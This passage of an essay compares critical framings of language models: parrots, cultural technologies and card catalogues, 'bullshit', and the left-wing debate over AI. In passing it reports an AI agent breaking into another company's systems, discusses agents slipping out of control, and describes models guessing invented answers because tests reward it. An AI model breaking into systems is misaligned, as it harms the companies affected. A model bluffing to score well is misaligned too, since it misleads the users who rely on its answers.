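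In October 2026, Salvaggio went through the parrot passage line by line. He defined a stochastic parrot as a system that produces fluent text "with no informed intention" and without accountability, and said his definition might differ from what the authors meant. He thinks the passage describes the generated text and what lies behind it, not everything a model contains. A chatbot may correctly report that a train has left because it can read a live timetable, but in his view the timetable is just more text for it to respond to.

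He doubts the paper's claim that no model of the reader's state of mind lies behind the text. Companies use people's ratings to adjust a chatbot to an imagined reader, so he thinks the text does reflect such a reader. He also considers the objection that the training data is full of people sharing their thoughts. He replies that a dog can go to church but can't be Catholic, meaning that the data contains the surface of those exchanges but not the intent.

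This reading is easier to defend than the claim that a network contains no model of anything. Experiments are still relevant to it, though, because Othello-GPT's output did depend on its internal model of the board. The timetable example has a similar weakness. If the train were late, the timetable would change, and so would the chatbot's answer. A passenger who reads the same timetable on her phone is also responding to text, but we would normally say she has learned something about the train.

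### The card catalogue

Other critics have replaced the parrot with a comparison to institutions. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue that people should stop thinking of large models as intelligent agents and treat them as a way to use what other people have written down.

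Farrell and colleagues call the models cultural technologies because they pass on information between people, as writing, print and libraries do, and social technologies because they summarise and reorganise that information, as markets and bureaucracies do. A market price, for example, leaves out nearly all the detail, but a builder who sees that timber has become more expensive can decide to use less of it without knowing whether the reason is a storm or a strike. Farrell and colleagues cite Chiang's JPEG comparison and agree that a model is a lossy copy of its training data, but they argue that losing detail also makes such a summary usable.

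Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, compares language models to the library card catalogues of his student days. Before computers, a library kept drawers of cards that listed its books by author, title and subject. The catalogue put readers in touch with other people's minds without having a mind itself. Shalizi thinks worrying about language models becoming uncontrollable superintelligences makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral.

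A model does more than a catalogue, because it combines what it retrieves. Shalizi writes that when someone asks for help with a job application, the system connects that person with the people who wrote hundreds or thousands of earlier letters. Researchers can partly trace this connection with influence functions, which estimate how much a particular training passage affected an answer. In the slides for a 2026 talk, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi shows an example from one such study and identifies its source as Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*.

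Shalizi also borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun, who used "intelligence" for a quality of individual people and "intellect" for what a society has stored up. Inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but millions who could never have invented it can learn to use it. Shalizi thinks large models offer this stored intellect. They have learned the formulas and conventions of nearly every kind of writing, including the fixed layout of a scientific paper, which helps readers find what they need.

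One expectation that follows from the catalogue view, but not from the parrot comparison, is that models will do worst on unusual cases, because training rewards good performance on average. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 applications to an office are ordinary and 50 are unusual. A system that gets 99% of the ordinary ones and 40% of the unusual ones right will handle about 960 correctly, while one that gets 95% and 90% right will handle about 948. Training for the best average favours the first system, even though it fails most people with unusual circumstances.

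In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi apply this to governments that use models to summarise letters from the public. The models are good at finding common complaints, but officials ask for comments partly to hear about problems nobody had thought of, and a summary may well leave out the one letter that describes such a problem. Farrell and Shalizi do expect models to be very good at translating between the jargons of different military services. In the United States, these jargons cause so much confusion that the Defense Department has a programme to standardise terms.

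They also expect disputes over what a summary omits. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain store owners then mixed good grain into worse, adding just enough to reach a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how such a technical-looking system worked against them. People whose cases a language model handles badly could be in the same position.

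McCoy and colleagues' cipher experiments support the claim about rare cases, though the effect was weaker in a reasoning model. The new proofs fit the catalogue view less well, because Farrell and colleagues expected models to be least accurate in entirely new situations, and an unsolved problem is about as unfamiliar as a case can be. But they also suggested that models might find unprecedented connections between distant bodies of work, and the Riemann proof may turn out to be an example.

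In Gopnik's own, stricter version of the theory, models can't innovate much because they have no direct contact with the world, as Farrell explains in Programmable Mutter's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (2025). Children discover new causes and effects by trying things out, and they do this better than language models. Mathematics is a poor test of her claim because proofs don't require physical experiments.

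Farrell points out that people can call the models cultural technologies while disagreeing with Gopnik about nearly everything else. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby thinks language works as a system of relations between signs, so he doesn't see it as a defect that a model's words have no direct connection to objects. He would reject the question Bender and Koller pose with their octopus. Underwood, also a literary scholar, describes "cultural technology" as a somewhat more positive response to the models than "parrots", and hopes the models will let people map and edit whole genres and habits of thought.

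### Whether a catalogue can act

The main objection to Shalizi's comparison is that a card catalogue does nothing until somebody opens a drawer, whereas an agent can send messages, run programs and, in the case of Hugging Face, break into another company's systems.

Shalizi anticipates part of this when he writes that asking a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. That may be right, but when a computer executes some of that text as commands, it can have the same effects as an agent's actions. He also says that the models don't reason or plan, and attributes any appearance of reasoning or planning to "embers of autoregression". But the cipher experiments behind that phrase didn't rule out other processes, and the rhyming couplet experiment found planning in a fairly ordinary sense.

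The comparison with bureaucracies fits agents much better. Farrell and Shalizi argue that markets and bureaucracies have no intentions, although people often talk as if they did. Such systems can still do terrible things, and no single person has to plan them. In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

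Shalizi tells another story in which it is hard to separate an organisation from a machine. In January 1956 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had written a program to prove theorems in logic, but their computer hadn't arrived. Simon gathered his wife, their three children, aged nine, eleven and thirteen, and some graduate students, and gave each person a card with instructions for one part of the program. The group proved the theorems by following the cards.

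However, the joke about feral catalogues is less persuasive if a model is like a bureaucracy. People have often failed to control markets and bureaucracies, and few people think it superstitious to worry about that. In an office run by people, a clerk can also refuse an order or warn a newspaper, a safeguard that a group of software agents may lack.

Farrell and Shalizi also argue that language models aren't optimisers. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce an error, but it doesn't follow that the finished model pursues anything. They cite research suggesting that models become less coherent, "hot messes", as they reason for longer. Incoherence would make an agent unreliable, though not necessarily safe.

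The view also relies on the idea that training makes a model reproduce the distribution of existing text. Shalizi grants in a note that developers can deliberately "tilt" this distribution, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback is partly an attempt to do so. Training on checkable answers tilts it further, and the more of a model's training is like this, the less the model resembles a catalogue of what people have written. Farrell and colleagues don't rule out artificial agents in principle, but they wrote in early 2025 that such systems were still very far from human abilities. That claim needs checking again with each new model.

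### Indifference to truth

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow recommend a ruder term, "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt held that a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Hicks and colleagues call bullshit "soft" when the speaker merely lacks concern for the truth, and "hard" when the speaker also wants to mislead people about what he is up to. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because its developers designed it to write text that sounds human.

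They prefer "bullshit" to "hallucination", which suggests that the system tries to perceive the world and sometimes fails. Their term also improves on Bender's phrase "by chance", because a bullshitter can be right most of the time. For example, a car salesman who says whatever will close the deal may still say many true things.

But Frankfurt's bullshitter is a person who could have cared about the truth. If a mere lack of concern is enough, a stopped clock and a horoscope generator also produce soft bullshit, and we learn little about language models in particular by using the term. One could instead apply it to the companies that build the models, which can care about the truth and have a legal duty not to deceive their customers. That would be an accusation against people, and would need evidence about what they knew.

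Developers can also make a model less indifferent to truth. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) traces many invented answers to the way tests are scored. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than "I don't know". If each wrong answer loses a point, the same guess loses 0.8 points on average, and a model trained on that score would learn to admit that it doesn't know.

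Salvaggio cites the same paper to support his claim that hallucinations are "mathematically impossible to eliminate". Kalai and colleagues argue something similar only about models straight after pretraining, and they point out that a system can always decline to answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for "can't answer" are active by default when someone asks about a person, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model sometimes invents facts when a name is familiar but it doesn't have the information. Because this mechanism responds to whether a name is familiar, the model isn't completely indifferent to the truth, though this falls short of caring about it.

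False statements from a model may also be harder to detect than those from people. Farrell describes research suggesting that people are quite good at noticing when others try to fool them. Two other scholars reply that a chatbot's mistakes may go unnoticed, because the model produces whatever sounds most likely, and the truth is often stranger. They predict that the gap between how true such text seems and how true it is will grow. The researchers Felix Simon and Sacha Altay have pointed out that the disasters for democracy many people expected from AI-generated misinformation haven't happened so far.

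### The complaint from the left

In February 2026 the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans argued in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* that left-wing writers had talked themselves into ignoring the technology. He quotes *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, which all describe chatbots as systems that only predict, calculate or rearrange. The novelist Cory Doctorow had called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". (A story in the socialist magazine *Jacobin* had made a similar complaint earlier, according to *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk*.)

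Kagan-Kans thinks remarks like "it predicts the next token" mislead people in the same way as the argument that carbon dioxide can't warm the planet because it makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. That figure is right, but it doesn't measure how much infrared radiation the gas absorbs.

Kagan-Kans criticises Bender more carefully. She and Koller wrote that a system trained only on form can't "in principle" learn meaning, and he points out that no improvement in the models could count against this. He accepts that Bender knows she is making a philosophical claim, but he thinks people who repeat it third-hand believe they are talking about what the models can do, and that this leaves them unprepared. In autumn 2025 *n+1* predicted that progress would stall, and three much stronger models came out within weeks.

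He also sees a contradiction when these writers warn that bosses will use AI to replace people but say that AI can't do people's jobs. The two claims are compatible, because a company can dismiss its staff and then offer a worse service. But a union would need to plan differently depending on how well the machine does the job.

The journalist Brian Merchant replied with *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He points to polls in which Americans are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, local campaigns that have stopped data centres, and popular laws in New York, Colorado and California. The public also largely supported American actors and screenwriters when they went on strike in 2023, partly to stop studios from using AI against them. Merchant argues that much of this came from left-wing and liberal criticism.

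Merchant answers the charge that the left has been absent, but not the charge that many writers misjudged where the technology was going. His examples also show that people can organise against a technology without agreeing about what it understands, since a studio can use even a mediocre script generator to push down writers' pay. Kagan-Kans has little evidence that comparisons made in magazines left anyone unprepared. He names several left-of-centre politicians who take AI seriously, including Bernie Sanders, and he doesn't show that any union or legislature made a worse decision because somebody called a chatbot autocomplete.

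Salvaggio wrote his essay about flocks partly as an answer to Kagan-Kans, and he concedes more than Merchant does, admitting that some "lazy critique" depends on the models being useless. He asks why a critic would start by trying to convince someone that a coding agent doesn't work when that person finds it helpful and is willing to hear about its environmental impact. Bracy goes further in *The Critics are Right* and largely accepts Kagan-Kans's complaint. She argues that progressives could still set the terms of the debate but need to settle on a consistent argument.

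*The Nation*, one of the magazines that Kagan-Kans criticised, has since published a very different view. He had quoted its claim that AI knows things only as a calculator knows that 2 plus 3 is 5. Seven months later, it ran the article telling "AI risk deniers" that their time had run out.
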